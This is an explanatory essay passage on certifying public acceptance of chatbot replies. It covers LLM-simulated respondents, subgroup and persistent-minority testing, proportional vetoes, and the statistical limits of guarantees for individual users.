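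*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025; revised June 2026) presents a method for deciding when to stop. The method needs a set of similar past questions that real people have answered.

1. The model simulates answers to every past question.
2. For each question, the researcher uses the first *k* simulated answers to calculate a confidence interval for the human average, widened to allow for the model's errors.
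3. The researcher counts how often the actual human average is outside the interval.
4. The chosen *k* is the largest number for which this happens on at most 2.5 percent of the questions, both at *k* and at every smaller number.

Huang and colleagues limit observed misses to 2.5 percent, half of what a 95 percent coverage target allows, because the human averages also come from samples. When an interval misses the true average, the sample average has about an even chance of falling on the same side of the true average as the interval, which may then contain it. The observed misses could therefore be only half of the real ones.

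Dividing *k* by the widening factor gives the model's effective human sample size. Huang and colleagues compare the model to a call centre staffed by a fixed number of real people. Asking more questions than there are staff only reaches the same people again. For yes-or-no questions, they prove that the effective size is roughly inversely proportional to

(human share − simulated share)² / (simulated share × (1 − simulated share)).

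In the example above, this is 0.07²/(0.95 × 0.05), or about 0.10. Dividing 1.96² by it gives 37, the number of simulated answers at which the margin of error was just wide enough to include the true value. Over many questions, the effective size depends on the larger gaps, because the intervals must contain the true value for nearly all of the questions.

They tested eight models on two datasets. One has 385 opinion questions on topics such as politics, science and health from Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, each with at least 400 human answers. The other has 412 multiple-choice questions from an online mathematics platform, each answered by at least 100 school students. The models received personas based on real respondents' characteristics, such as education and religion for the opinion questions and age and gender for the mathematics questions. The researchers repeatedly chose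 *k* using three-fifths of the questions and checked it on the rest.

On the opinion questions, GPT-4o did best, and its simulated answers were about as informative as answers from 58 people. On school mathematics, every model was equivalent to about 20 people or fewer. On the test questions, the intervals missed the average at close to the target rate or below it. The mathematical guarantee is weaker, because with 231 opinion questions to choose *k*, it ensures only about 86 percent coverage when the target is 95.

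A model worth 58 people for estimating average opinion doesn't thereby qualify for a certificate, even though 29 unanimous raters can support a 90 percent claim. The opinion answers were scored from −1 to 1, and their average doesn't determine how many people reach an acceptance threshold. The mathematics question was what share of students answer correctly, which is closer to an acceptance share. But even if a model worth 20 people counted as 20 real raters, unanimity would support only an 86 percent claim.

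The coverage is also an average over questions, which causes the same problem as singling out replies that nine raters have accepted. Suppose a developer simulates respondents for 1,000 replies, and the intervals are right for 950 of them. The developer then publishes claims about the 100 replies with the highest simulated acceptance. All 50 wrong intervals could be among those 100, because a model that overlooks an objection will overestimate acceptance. Half of the published claims could therefore be false even though the intervals have 95 percent coverage.

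The newest model in this study was GPT-5 mini, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the results do not show how many human respondents a leading model of late 2026 is equivalent to. The ranking also gives no reason to assume steady progress, since GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest models, came third on opinion questions. A developer can apply the method to its own model if it has human answers to a few hundred similar questions. For acceptance certificates, those answers should be judgements of similar outputs, made with the same acceptance line.

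### Do models reproduce disagreement?

A model can predict the majority's view well and still fail to predict how many people disagree with it. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* by asking language models what share of people would label a text as hateful or emotional, or prefer one chatbot answer to another, and comparing the predictions with real labels.

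On items that had strongly divided people, DeepSeek-R1 and related reasoning models predicted the split less accurately than ordinary chat models, coming closer to it in only 9 of 50 comparisons. Developers train these reasoning models largely on mathematics and code, where answers are right or wrong. In a sample of explanations that the researchers read, those from reasoning models usually assumed that everyone would apply the instructions in the same way, while those from chat models took people's different backgrounds into account. Longer reasoning rarely improved the reasoning models' predictions. Chat models predicted the split better when they wrote out their reasoning first, so reasoning itself may not be the problem.

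The errors were large even for the better models. For chatbot preferences, the lowest average error from prompting a model on the divisive items was 18 points. The minority on each of these items was between a third and a half, so answering "50 percent" every time could never be off by more than 17 points. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on human labels had an average error of 9 points, and it beat the best prompted models on four of the five datasets. Each item had only a handful of labels, so part of every error is noise in the human figures. These models, too, are from 2025 or earlier.

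Asking the model directly for a percentage almost always matched the human split better than asking ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. A developer who generates many simulated verdicts may therefore get a worse estimate than one who asks a single question about the whole population.

Developers can also train a judge to predict percentages. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, rewarded a model according to how close its stated probability *r* was to a single vote, which counts as 1 or 0. The reward is 1 minus the squared difference. If a share *P* of people would vote 1, the average reward is

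1 − *P*(1 − *r*)² − (1 − *P*)*r*²,

which is highest when *r* = *P*. The model therefore does best by stating the true share, although it never sees more than one vote per question. With the same total number of votes, training on 50,000 questions with one vote each worked better than a different training method that used 5,000 questions with ten votes each.

Even the best version's predictions were typically off by about 28 points. The votes came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas, so the main results show how well one model can learn to predict another model's simulated panel. If that panel understates dissent, the trained judge will learn to understate it too.

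### Screening before human tests

Simulated panels can help developers choose which outputs to test with people, even if the panels are inaccurate. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate replies: 100 good ones with an acceptance share of 98 percent, and 900 poor ones with an acceptance share of 70 percent. A simulated panel passes 80 percent of the good replies and 20 percent of the poor ones.

| | Replies tested | Human ratings | Good replies certified |
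|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 1,000 | 29,000 | 56 |
| Screening first | 260 | 7,540 | 45 |

Almost none of the poor replies pass the 29-rater test, with or without screening. Screening loses 11 good replies but reduces the number of ratings needed per certified reply from about 520 to 170. As with any fresh panel, the risk of certifying a given poor reply stays below 5 percent. Errors in the simulation cause the developer to lose some good replies and waste some ratings, but they don't weaken the human test.

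Screening works less well near the threshold. A model whose predictions are off by 18 points can't reliably distinguish a reply that 89 percent of people accept from one that 95 percent accept. The developer can still use it to find possible objections and address them before paying for a human panel.

### When predictions can enter a certificate

Prediction-powered inference is the clearest way to include predictions in a published claim. The human-rated cases must be a random sample of the people and outputs that the claim covers, and the developer must finish building the model that predicts ratings before seeing the human ratings for those cases. Otherwise the correction based on those ratings will underestimate the model's errors. The certificate should specify whether the claim is about one output or an average over many. It should also include the result from the human ratings alone,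 so that an auditor can see how much the published result depends on the model.

A developer can also make the predictor part of the system. Suppose a filter estimates the acceptance share of each reply before the user sees it and replaces those with low estimates with a short text that everyone accepts. In the uneven system, one reply in five is contested, so the claim that 95 percent of outputs each have an acceptance share of at least 90 percent is false. If the filter catches 90 percent of the contested replies, only 2 percent of the outputs that users see are contested, and the claim becomes true.

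The certificate doesn't require anyone to trust the filter, because people rate random outputs from the complete system, including the replacement texts. But a better filter makes the system more likely to pass. This system would have only a 20 percent chance of passing the earlier test, with 79 outputs and 50 raters per output, because one contested reply is enough to fail. If the filter caught 98 percent of the contested replies, that chance would rise to 73 percent.

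## Minorities that are outvoted again and again

A certificate puts an upper bound on the share of people who reject an output, but it doesn't record who they are. Suppose a developer certifies ten replies on different subjects, and exactly 90 percent of adults accept each one. The share of adults who accept all ten could be anything from 0 to 90 percent.

| Who rejects the replies | Accept all ten | Reject exactly one | Reject all ten |
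|---|---|---|---|
| A different tenth of adults each time | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| People whose rejections are independent | 35% | 39% | Almost nobody |
| The same tenth every time | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Suppose 10 percent of adults reject each of ten replies. If the rejections never overlap, every adult rejects exactly one reply. If they overlap completely, the same tenth of adults rejects all ten. If they are independent, about 35 percent of adults (0.9¹⁰) accept all ten. The developer could earn the same ten certificates in all three cases.

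A large share of people who accept every reply can be a bad sign. If 90 percent of adults accept each of ten replies, a developer can truthfully advertise that 90 percent accept all ten only when the same tenth of the public rejects every reply. If a different tenth rejects each reply, everybody accepts nine of the ten, but nobody accepts them all.

A higher threshold for each reply narrows the range. If each of *k* replies is accepted by a share *p* of the population, at most *k*(1 − *p*) of the population rejects at least one reply, so at least 1 − *k*(1 − *p*) accepts them all. If 99 percent of adults accept each of the ten replies, at least 90 percent accept all ten, and at most 1 percent reject all ten.

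### Finding out whether the same people reject

In all three cases, 10 percent of raters reject each reply, so the developer can tell the cases apart only if each rater judges several replies. The simplest measure is the repeat rate, which is the share of people rejecting one reply who also reject another. It is 0 percent when different people reject each reply, 10 percent when rejections are independent and 100 percent when the same people always reject.

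Two judgements per person are enough to estimate the repeat rate, but not the size of the group that keeps rejecting. In one population, 5 percent of people might reject every reply while everyone else rejects about 5 percent of replies. In another, 19 percent of people might reject just over half of the replies while everyone else accepts them all. Both populations have an average acceptance rate of 90 percent and a repeat rate of 53 percent. Ten judgements per person would tell them apart, because 5 percent of the first population would reject all ten replies and almost nobody in the second would.

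A developer can also certify that few people reject a large part of what a chatbot writes. The developer shows ten random replies to each of 95 random adults, drawing new replies for each person, and passes the chatbot if nobody rejects five or more. Someone who would reject half of the chatbot's replies has a 62 percent chance of rejecting at least five out of ten. If more than 5 percent of adults would reject half or more, each sampled adult has at least a 3.1 percent chance (0.05 × 0.62) of rejecting five or more, and the chatbot passes less than 5 percent of the time. If every adult would reject a tenth of the replies, it passes about 86 percent of the time.

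This test takes 950 ratings, roughly half as many as the simplest test of a two-level claim. A careless rater who rejects everything looks like a persistent dissenter, so the developer should mix in a few replies that an attentive person has little reason to reject, such as the correct answer to a simple sum.

### The objection from democratic theory

Political philosophers call a group a persistent minority if it loses every vote. The entry on democracy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this can happen when voters divide into blocs whose members all vote alike, and gives indigenous peoples within developed societies as an example. The majority may try to treat the minority well, but by a standard the minority doesn't share. Similarly, if 90 percent of people accept a chatbot's replies about a small religious group, they may sincerely consider the replies respectful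 even if the group's members don't.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality*, argues that creating persistent minorities weakens a democracy's legitimate authority. His argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, starts from people's interests in correcting for each other's biases and in living in a world that makes sense to them. When people disagree about how to run a society, giving each of them an equal say lets everyone see that they are being treated as equals. But if one group never gets its way, everyone can also see that the society is setting back that group's basic interests. Equal votes then no longer show equal treatment, and the democracy loses authority, at least over the minority.

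Philosophers disagree about what the minority can complain of. In *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, Ingham and Kolodny (2023) imagine a place where 2,000,001 white voters support white supremacy in every referendum and 1,000,000 black voters oppose it. Black voters might object that their preferences go unmet, that the resulting policies oppress them, or that white voters as a group always decide the outcome.

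Another philosopher, Arash Abizadeh, argues that each black voter also has less power as an individual. One defence of this claim is that if a white voter had voted the other way, whatever changed his vote would probably have changed other white voters' votes too, so he would still have won. Ingham and Kolodny reply with the example of a man who prays for rain only when the forecast predicts it. If he hadn't prayed, the forecast and the day would probably both have been dry, yet he has no power over the weather. They argue that to measure a voter's power, we should change that one vote and leave its causes as they were. A white voter who switched sides alone would lose, just as black voters do.

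This disagreement matters for certificates because the repeat rate measures only unmet preferences. People can repeatedly reject harmless replies or accept one that harms them without their noticing. An auditor worried about oppression has to examine what the replies say and how people use them, as well as count rejections.

The objection is also weaker for most chatbots than for states, because a law binds the people who voted against it. The letter about disaster relief is more like a law than the voucher reply is, since applicants can't get a decision from anyone else.

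### Who should be able to block a certificate

Under majority rule, a group with 49 percent of the votes can lose every time. A 90 percent threshold protects minorities better, since any group larger than a tenth of the population can block a certificate if all its members reject the reply. Smaller groups can still lose every time. Supermajority rules also tend to favour the status quo, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If a developer releases only certified replies, a blocked reply leaves users with the old version or a refusal, which other minorities may like even less.

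One answer to the objection is that any threshold below unanimity allows some people to be outvoted. The people who reject a reply form a group with an acceptance share of zero, however few they are. Some people will also lose more often than others by chance. If rejections of the ten replies are independent, about 7 percent of people reject three or more, though nothing connects these people. Requiring unanimity would defeat one purpose of a voting rule, which is to settle matters when people disagree.

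Some minorities may deserve no veto. Abizadeh holds that democratic equality does not require compensating libertarians or Bolsheviks for always being outvoted. He therefore defines persistent minorities by their social position, such as language, ethnicity, class or geography. Ingham and Kolodny answer that his theory of power doesn't justify this restriction. If Bolshevik voters always follow their leaders and everyone else always votes the opposite way, each Bolshevik is outnumbered in the same way as a member of a racial minority.

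*When Should the Majority Rule?* distinguishes protections for a minority's rights from protections for its interests. The US Bill of Rights protects individual rights, while the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block a law, protects that minority's interests but arguably not its rights. This distinction seems more useful to a developer. Suppose a tenth of adults reject every reply that treats women as men's equals. The fact that they are outvoted each time is no reason to change the replies. But the developer has a good reason to change a series of replies that a tenth reject because each one insults their religion, even if every reply has its certificate.

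Minorities can also have influence without winning. In a Duke University thesis, Su (2019) asks whether democracy can be fair to its constant losers, criticises two accounts based on procedural fairness, and proposes deliberative power instead. A developer could apply a similar idea by asking raters who repeatedly reject replies for their reasons and having them help rewrite those replies. New raters would then need to judge the new versions.

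### Testing each group separately

A claim about all adults can be true even when acceptance within a group is much lower. If 90 percent of the population accepts a reply, acceptance in a group that makes up a fraction *g* of the population can be as low as 1 − 0.1/*g*. That is 80 percent for half of the population, 50 percent for a fifth and zero for a tenth. The developer can rule this out by claiming instead that the acceptance share is at least 90 percent in each of, say, 20 named groups.

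To certify this claim, the developer needs 29 random raters from each of the 20 groups, or 580 in total, and all of them must accept. The 20 tests don't require a correction, unlike choosing among 100 versions of a reply, because the developer publishes nothing unless every group passes. If the claim is false, at least one group has an acceptance share below 90 percent. The probability that all 29 raters from that group accept is below 4.7 percent, and the other 19 tests can only make publication less likely.

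The developer does need a correction if it publishes a list of the groups that passed, because each test is then another chance to list a group wrongly. If all 20 groups had acceptance just below 90 percent, the chance of listing at least one of them would be

1 − (1 − 0.9²⁹)²⁰ ≈ 62 percent.

The Bonferroni correction allows each test a risk of 0.05/20, or 0.25 percent. Each group then needs 57 unanimous raters, because 0.9⁵⁷ is just below 0.25 percent and 0.9⁵⁶ is just above it. The study needs 1,140 raters in total, but it can produce a useful result even if some groups fail.

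Testing the single claim about all 20 groups takes relatively few raters, but the test is hard to pass. Even if 98 percent of people in every group accept the reply, the chance that all 580 raters accept it is about 1 in 120,000. Using more raters per group helps a good deal.

| Raters per group | Rejections allowed per group | Total raters | Chance that all 20 groups pass if 98% accept in each |
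|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 580 | Under 0.001% |
| 103 | 5 | 2,060 | 70% |
| 179 | 11 | 3,580 | Over 99% |

### Small, overlapping and unnamed groups

A random sample of 1,000 adults contains only about ten people from a group that makes up 1 percent of the population. If all ten accept, the result supports a claim of only 74 percent acceptance in that group. The developer would have to recruit about 2,900 adults this way to find 29 members of the group, so it should sample small groups separately.

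One person can count towards several groups, as long as the raters counted for each group are a random sample of it. For example, a 30-year-old woman can be one of the 29 women and one of the 29 people under 35. But even when broad groups pass, a combination of them, such as women under 35, may still fail. Suppose the four combinations in this table are equally large.

| Acceptance share | Degree | No degree |
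|---|---|---|
| Women | 80% | 100% |
| Men | 100% | 80% |

The acceptance share is exactly 90 percent among women, men, people with a degree and people without one, but not among women with a degree or men without one. The number of raters needed to test every combination grows quickly with the number of traits. Six traits with three values each produce 729 combinations, which would take 21,141 raters at 29 per combination.

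The people who keep rejecting outputs may also share no trait that the developer has recorded. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, looked for such groups with a language model that read some of each person's ratings and wrote a short profile of their values, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model, trained on other people's ratings, used the profile to predict that person's ratings of other items.

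To find groups, the researchers searched 100 of these profiles for the two, four or eight that best predicted everyone's ratings when they assigned each person to the closest profile. They compared these groups with the most predictive single demographic trait in three large datasets.

| Dataset | Best demographic grouping | Clusters that predicted ratings better |
|---|---|---|
| DICES (safety of chatbot conversations) | Country | 2 |
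| OpinionQA (US opinion survey) | Political ideology | 4 |
| Hate speech ratings | Religiosity | 4 |

In the opinion survey, the clusters largely followed a known political divide, with one made up almost entirely of conservatives and another mostly of liberals. In DICES, every demographic group was spread almost evenly across four clusters, which differed mainly in how sensitive people were to toxic language. A developer who tested DICES raters by age, gender and ethnicity might therefore find no group that stood out, even if the most sensitive raters rejected one output after another.

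The comparison somewhat favours the clusters, because the method assigns people to them using their earlier ratings, which demographic grouping doesn't use. The clusters also worked less well for hate speech than for DICES and the opinion survey. Sorensen and colleagues can't tell whether the method failed to find the right groups or whether people's disagreements about hate speech don't fall into a few types.

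A developer could use the same approach in a certificate. It would ask raters about a fixed set of outputs, sort the raters into clusters by their answers, and then test the new reply on 29 people from each cluster. It must not sort raters by their answers to the reply it wants to certify, since that could put everyone who rejects the reply into one cluster, which would be certain to fail the test. These clusters protect people for their views, not their social position, so the developer also has to decide whether every cluster deserves that protection, including those that Abizadeh's libertarians and Bolsheviks might well form.

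### Support in the least satisfied group

A developer can rank proposals by their support in the group that likes them least, instead of testing each group against a threshold. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) did this in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* to write policies on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Americans wrote proposals and voted on some of them, and the researchers used vote inference to estimate the missing votes. They then scored each proposal by its lowest estimated agreement in any demographic group. GPT-4 turned the best-scoring proposals into policy clauses, which the researchers revised with advice from experts and the public.

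Two proposals for handling disputed vaccine information show what this score adds. Each had 55 percent agreement among 273 participants. One was to give people all the available information and refer them to the CDC, the US public health agency. The other was to say that there is a debate and set out the arguments.

| Proposal | Everyone | Youngest group | Oldest group | Religious | Not religious |
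|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer people to the CDC | 55% | 46% | 63% | 55% | 55% |
| Set out the arguments | 55% | 55% | 55% | 59% | 51% |

Among these groups, the CDC proposal's lowest agreement is 46 percent and the other proposal's is 51 percent, so the other proposal ranks higher. But the youngest group had only 82 people, for whom the usual margin of error is about 11 points, so a gap this small could easily be due to chance. The lowest of many results also tends to be lower than that group's true rate of agreement. Suppose 90 percent of every group would accept a reply. If 100 people from each of 20 groups judge it, the lowest result will typically be about 84 percent. A developer who rewrites the reply to please that group may be responding to noise.

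Each of the three policies took two weeks and about $10,000 to produce, with more than 1,500 participants. In the final votes, overall support ranged from 75 to 81 percent, and the lowest support in any segment from 70 to 75 percent. Support was impressively even across segments, given that they included political parties and religions. But no policy came near 90 percent overall, so similar support across groups does not show that a certificate is achievable.

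For PARETO, the dataset from their study of political replies, Stray and colleagues divided participants by the side they took on each issue instead of by party. They ruled out any reply if another pleased one side more without pleasing the other less, and from the rest they picked the one with the most equal approval from the two sides. The two-sided reply was best by this standard on 60 percent of issues, and no other type was best on more than 15 percent.

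Every issue had a reply with a mean approval score above 0.60 from both sides, though a mean score doesn't show what share of people accepted the reply. Approval was just under 10 percent lower on average for a two-sided reply than for one that took a person's own side, but the drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26 percent among conservatives on abortion and 14 percent among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to people's disapproval of including the other side at all, since every two-sided reply gave each side one paragraph. Better wording may not win these people over, and they could become a persistent minority if a chatbot always presents both sides.

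PARETO gives some reason to hope that the losers change from issue to issue. Many participants took the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the general liberal-conservative divide. But the ordinary replies of four of the five AI models were more popular with the liberal side on average. The gap was widest for GPT, whose replies averaged 0.72 approval from liberals and 0.60 from conservatives. Someone who takes the conservative side on most issues would therefore tend to be less satisfied repeatedly. Each participant rated replies on four issues, so a researcher could use the dataset to calculate how often the same people give low scores.

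### Vetoes in proportion to size

All these methods need a list of groups. The proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, protects every possible group, and gives larger groups more power to block. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, adapt it to statements written by a language model, which can produce an endless supply. A group that makes up a fraction *t* of the population can block a statement if there is a set of other statements that

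- every member of the group prefers to it, and
- make up more than 1 − *t* of what the model produces.

For example, a group of 30 percent of the population can block a statement if its members all prefer the same alternatives to it and those alternatives make up more than 70 percent of the model's output. The core consists of the statements that no group can block.

To find a statement that minorities cannot block, the developer has the model write many statements, picks a person at random, deletes the statement that this person likes least, and repeats this until one is left. Suppose there are 11 statements and ten people each delete one. To block the survivor, any three of them would need eight statements that they all prefer to it, since eight is the smallest number above 70 percent of 11. But each of the three deleted a statement that they liked less than the survivor, so there are at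 most seven that all three could prefer.

To extend the result from a sample to a population, Chooi and colleagues add a small tolerance ε, so that blocking requires alternatives making up more than 1 − *t* + ε. The number of statements and people to sample then depends on ε and the confidence level, but not on population size. With ε at 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, their formula still requires about 10,800 statements, and the first person would have to find the worst of them. They also prove that the number must grow in proportion to 1/ε² for any method.

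The veto core can exclude outputs that a flat 90 percent rule would certify, and include outputs that the flat rule would reject. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes a neutral summary 99 percent of the time and otherwise insults a minority. If the minority is 2 percent of the population, it can block the insult, because the neutral summaries it prefers make up more than 98 percent of the output. The flat rule would certify the insult if everyone else accepted it. Now suppose a model produces two statements equally often and 60 percent of people prefer the first. That statement is in the core even if the other 40 percent find it unacceptable, but the flat rule would reject it.

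| | Flat 90% rule | Proportional veto core |
|---|---|---|
| What people are asked | Is this acceptable? | Which do you prefer? |
| Who can block | Any group above 10% that rejects the output | Any group that agrees on enough better alternatives |
| Can every output fail? | Yes | No, with any tolerance above zero |
| What the result depends on | The acceptance line | The mix of statements the model produces |

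The last row describes a weakness of the veto core: whoever controls the model can weaken a minority's veto by making the model produce fewer of the statements that the minority prefers. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that people must find the mix of statements broadly acceptable. A developer could use both rules, choosing a statement by deletion and then testing it on new raters against the 90 percent threshold.

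A veto protects a small group from the worst statements, but it doesn't ensure that the group ever gets one it likes. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) aim for that in *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. They point out that if slightly more than half of people prefer one reply to another, standard training methods produce a model that always gives the majority's favourite. Their method gives each reply a probability of at least a certain fraction of the share of people who like it best. It needs no group labels, because it works out the possible shares from people's choices between pairs of replies. These choices don't determine the shares exactly, so the result is only roughly proportional.

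Treating a minority proportionally can conflict with an acceptance certificate. Suppose 90 percent of people accept only version A of a reply and the other 10 percent accept only version B. If the chatbot always gives version A, every reply meets a 90 percent threshold, but the same 10 percent of people never get a reply they accept. If it gives version B at random 10 percent of the time, in proportion to the minority's size, the average acceptance rate falls from 90 to 82 percent, and it is no longer true that 95 percent of outputs are each accepted by at least 90 percent of people. To keep that claim true, the developer can give version B at most 5 percent of the time, which is half the minority's proportional share.

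## What the guarantee promises to one person

A developer who has certified the voucher reply might reason like this about one of its readers:

1. At least 90 percent of adults in this country accept the reply.
2. Anna is an adult in this country.
3. So there is at least a 90 percent chance that Anna accepts the reply.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if the first premise is certainly true. The premises show only that someone who picks an adult at random has at least a 90 percent chance of picking a person who accepts. To say the same of Anna, the developer also needs the premise that it knows nothing about her that bears on whether she would accept the reply. That may be true if Anna is an anonymous visitor, but her friends do know such things, and so does Anna once she has read the reply.

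When statistical prediction of behaviour was still new, psychologists argued about whether a group's rate gives the probability for one of its members. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, quotes Gordon Allport, who in 1942 called it a "fatal non-sequitur" to say that a delinquent has an 80 percent chance of reoffending because 80 percent of delinquents from similar homes do. In Allport's view, the causes in that person's life make reoffending either certain or impossible. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill later answered a similar objection from doctors, writing that if every patient were unique, doctors could learn nothing from earlier patients either.

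The psychologist Paul Meehl came to a view closer to Hill's, but he also gave an example of how the missing premise can fail. In it, records show that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg, so anyone who knows about it should put his chance of going at nearly zero, even though the records are correct.

But extra knowledge doesn't always improve predictions. Recht cites a review of 136 comparisons between statistical rules and expert judgement. The rules were clearly better in 46 percent of them and about as good in 48 percent, while the experts were clearly better in fewer than 6 percent. So a developer with a hunch that people of Anna's age dislike the reply should keep using the overall rate until it has data on that age group.

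### The reference class problem

Suppose Anna belongs to a small religious group that runs its own schools, and the reply's paragraph against vouchers argues that such schools shouldn't get public money. The developer has unusually good data and can look up what share of people accept the reply in groups that resemble Anna more and more closely.

| What the developer takes into account | Acceptance share among matching people |
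|---|---|
| Anna is an adult | 91% |
| She is also a parent | 94% |
| She also belongs to the religious group | 35% |
| Her children also attend one of its schools | 20% |
| Everything about her | 0% or 100% |

Each figure is correct for the group it describes, and Anna belongs to every one of those groups. Philosophers call the choice of group the reference class problem. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) explains why adding more detail doesn't solve it. There is no reason to expect the figures to converge as detail is added, and the matching group shrinks until only one person is left.

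Dawid calls the rate among people who match someone on chosen characteristics an "individualized risk". This rate can be very useful, but it is that person's own risk only if the characteristics include everything relevant or nothing else relevant is known. For Anna, 91 percent is a reasonable forecast if we know only that she is an adult, but a bad one if we also know about the school.

The developer could also look at how often Anna accepts other replies. In one of Dawid's examples, a student called Karl is about to take a statistics exam. His chance of failing could be the rate at which he fails other exams or the rate at which other students fail statistics. These usually differ, and neither uses all the available information. Karl's two rates correspond to a row average and a column average in the earlier acceptance table, which has a row for each person and a column for each output.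 Anna may accept 97 percent of the chatbot's replies, and 91 percent of adults may accept this one, but neither figure reflects her children's school.

Some philosophers treat the problem as a flaw in defining probability as a frequency. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the main rival definitions, including probability as degree of belief, have versions of it too. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues instead that it isn't really a problem. The paper separates the question of whether each event has one true probability from the question of which reference class to choose. Even if there is no true probability for Anna, the developer still has to decide which figure to use.

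The choice can matter a great deal. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and applied them all to the same 100 patients. The models differed in their type, in how they handled the measurements and in which hospital's patients they were trained on. Their average accuracy was high, but the middle 95 percent of the estimates for each patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, even when each model was trained on 10,000 patients. For one patient they spanned 99 points. When only the sample of patients varied, increasing its size from 400 to 10,000 reduced the average span from 22 points to 4. More data therefore removed most of the sampling error but very little of the difference between reasonable models' estimates. A developer that uses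 a model to predict whether Anna will accept an output should expect the estimate to depend on the choice of model too.

Such predictions can still be tested across many people. About 70 percent of the people to whom a developer assigns a 70 percent chance of acceptance should accept, and this should also hold within any subset the developer could pick out using the information behind the forecasts. Dawid shows that over an endless sequence of people, any two sets of forecasts that use the same information and pass all such tests must converge. But a developer could change the forecasts for any finite number of people and still pass the tests, so passing them never establishes the right figure for Anna.

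### The price of covering every subgroup

If the developer can't make a promise to each person, it might try to promise that no sizeable group will be badly served. For example, it might promise at least 90 percent acceptance in every possible group that contains at least a tenth of the population. Testing 20 named groups can't show that this promise holds, because the people who reject the system's outputs may share a trait that nobody thought to name.

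Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the arithmetic for a similar guarantee about predictions. If 1 percent of the population rejects the reply, the worst possible case is a group of exactly a tenth that includes all of them. The rejection rate in that group is 0.01/0.1, or 10 percent, which is just acceptable. If 2 percent of the population rejects the reply, a group made up of those people and another 8 percent of the population has a rejection rate of 20 percent. Total rejection must therefore be at most

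0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent.

In general, the limit is the rejection rate allowed in each group multiplied by the size of the smallest group covered. The zero-rejection rule then gives the number of raters needed for 95 percent confidence.

| Smallest group covered | Highest total rejection allowed | Unanimous raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole population | 10% | 29 |
| Half | 5% | 59 |
| A fifth | 2% | 149 |
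| A tenth | 1% | 299 |
| A hundredth | 0.1% | 2,995 |

Recruiting 299 people is affordable, but finding a reply that 99 percent of people accept is harder. Even if 99.5 percent of people accept a reply, there is only a 22 percent chance that all 299 raters will. A reply about school vouchers will probably never qualify, however carefully the developer words it.

The promise may also be stronger than anyone needs. It covers groups defined by religion or disability, but also groups whose members share only a dislike of the reply. To exclude groups of the second kind, a developer would have to go back to listing the groups that count.

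### Why no method can guarantee a result for each person

Conformal methods can set a floor that the next person's score will probably reach. But the usual guarantee is marginal, meaning it averages over everyone who might come next. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95 percent of patients but could be wrong for every patient under 25. Anna would want a floor that people exactly like her reach at least 90 percent of the time.

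Vovk and, separately, Lei and Wasserman proved earlier that no useful method can guarantee this for everyone without further assumptions. Suppose 10,000 people score the reply, and the developer records so much about each of them that none matches Anna exactly. Even if all 10,000 give it at least 80 out of 100, the data are still compatible with anyone exactly like Anna giving it 0. A guarantee made without further assumptions has to allow for that possibility. Anna's floor would therefore have to be 0, which gives her no information, in at least nine studies out of ten.

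Barber and colleagues then proved that it helps very little to promise 90 percent only within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, where a group can be described by any combination of recorded characteristics. No method can give predictions that are narrower on average than those of a method that aims for 99 percent overall, or of a variant that sometimes gives no usable prediction. For a single reply, the simple method uses the lowest of 99 randomly sampled scores as the floor. The next person's score then reaches that floor with probability at least 99 percent, so the score of a random member of any such group reaches it with probability at least 90 percent.

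These results depend on two conditions, and relaxing either one makes more possible.

- **Nobody shares an exact description.** If the developer records only age band and religion, many people have the same description as Anna, and it can calculate a floor for them from their own scores.
- **Anything can happen between one person and the next.** If the developer assumes that similar people give similar scores, it can learn about Anna from people who resemble her. The guarantee is then only approximate, though it improves as the sample grows, and it depends on the assumption.

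Without an assumption about similarity, the developer can still limit which groups the promise covers. Barber and colleagues suggest using groups that each consist of everyone within some distance of a given person, so that Anna's floor would be right for people broadly like her. Whether this works depends on how flexible the collection of groups is. They measure this by its VC dimension, the largest number of people among whom the groups can pick out every possible subset. For groups of this kind, the VC dimension is the number of recorded characteristics plus one.

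With *n* people in the sample and groups that contain at least a fraction δ of the population, useful floors are possible if the VC dimension is well below δ*n*/(log *n*)². If the VC dimension is 2*n* + 2 or more, the developer can do no better than the simple method, at least under a slightly stronger form of the guarantee. With 1,000 people, the developer reaches that limit at 2,001 characteristics. A developer that describes people by age, education and a few other traits is far below the limit, but one that uses thousands of numbers calculated from their chat histories may not be.

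*Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) describes several later methods that relax the promise in other ways. A method by Gibbs and colleagues (2025) covers a fixed list of groups that may overlap, so Anna's floor can be valid for parents and for members of her religion at once. A method by Hore and Barber gives a guarantee for a slightly altered copy of the new person's characteristics, which is achievable but hard to explain to that person.

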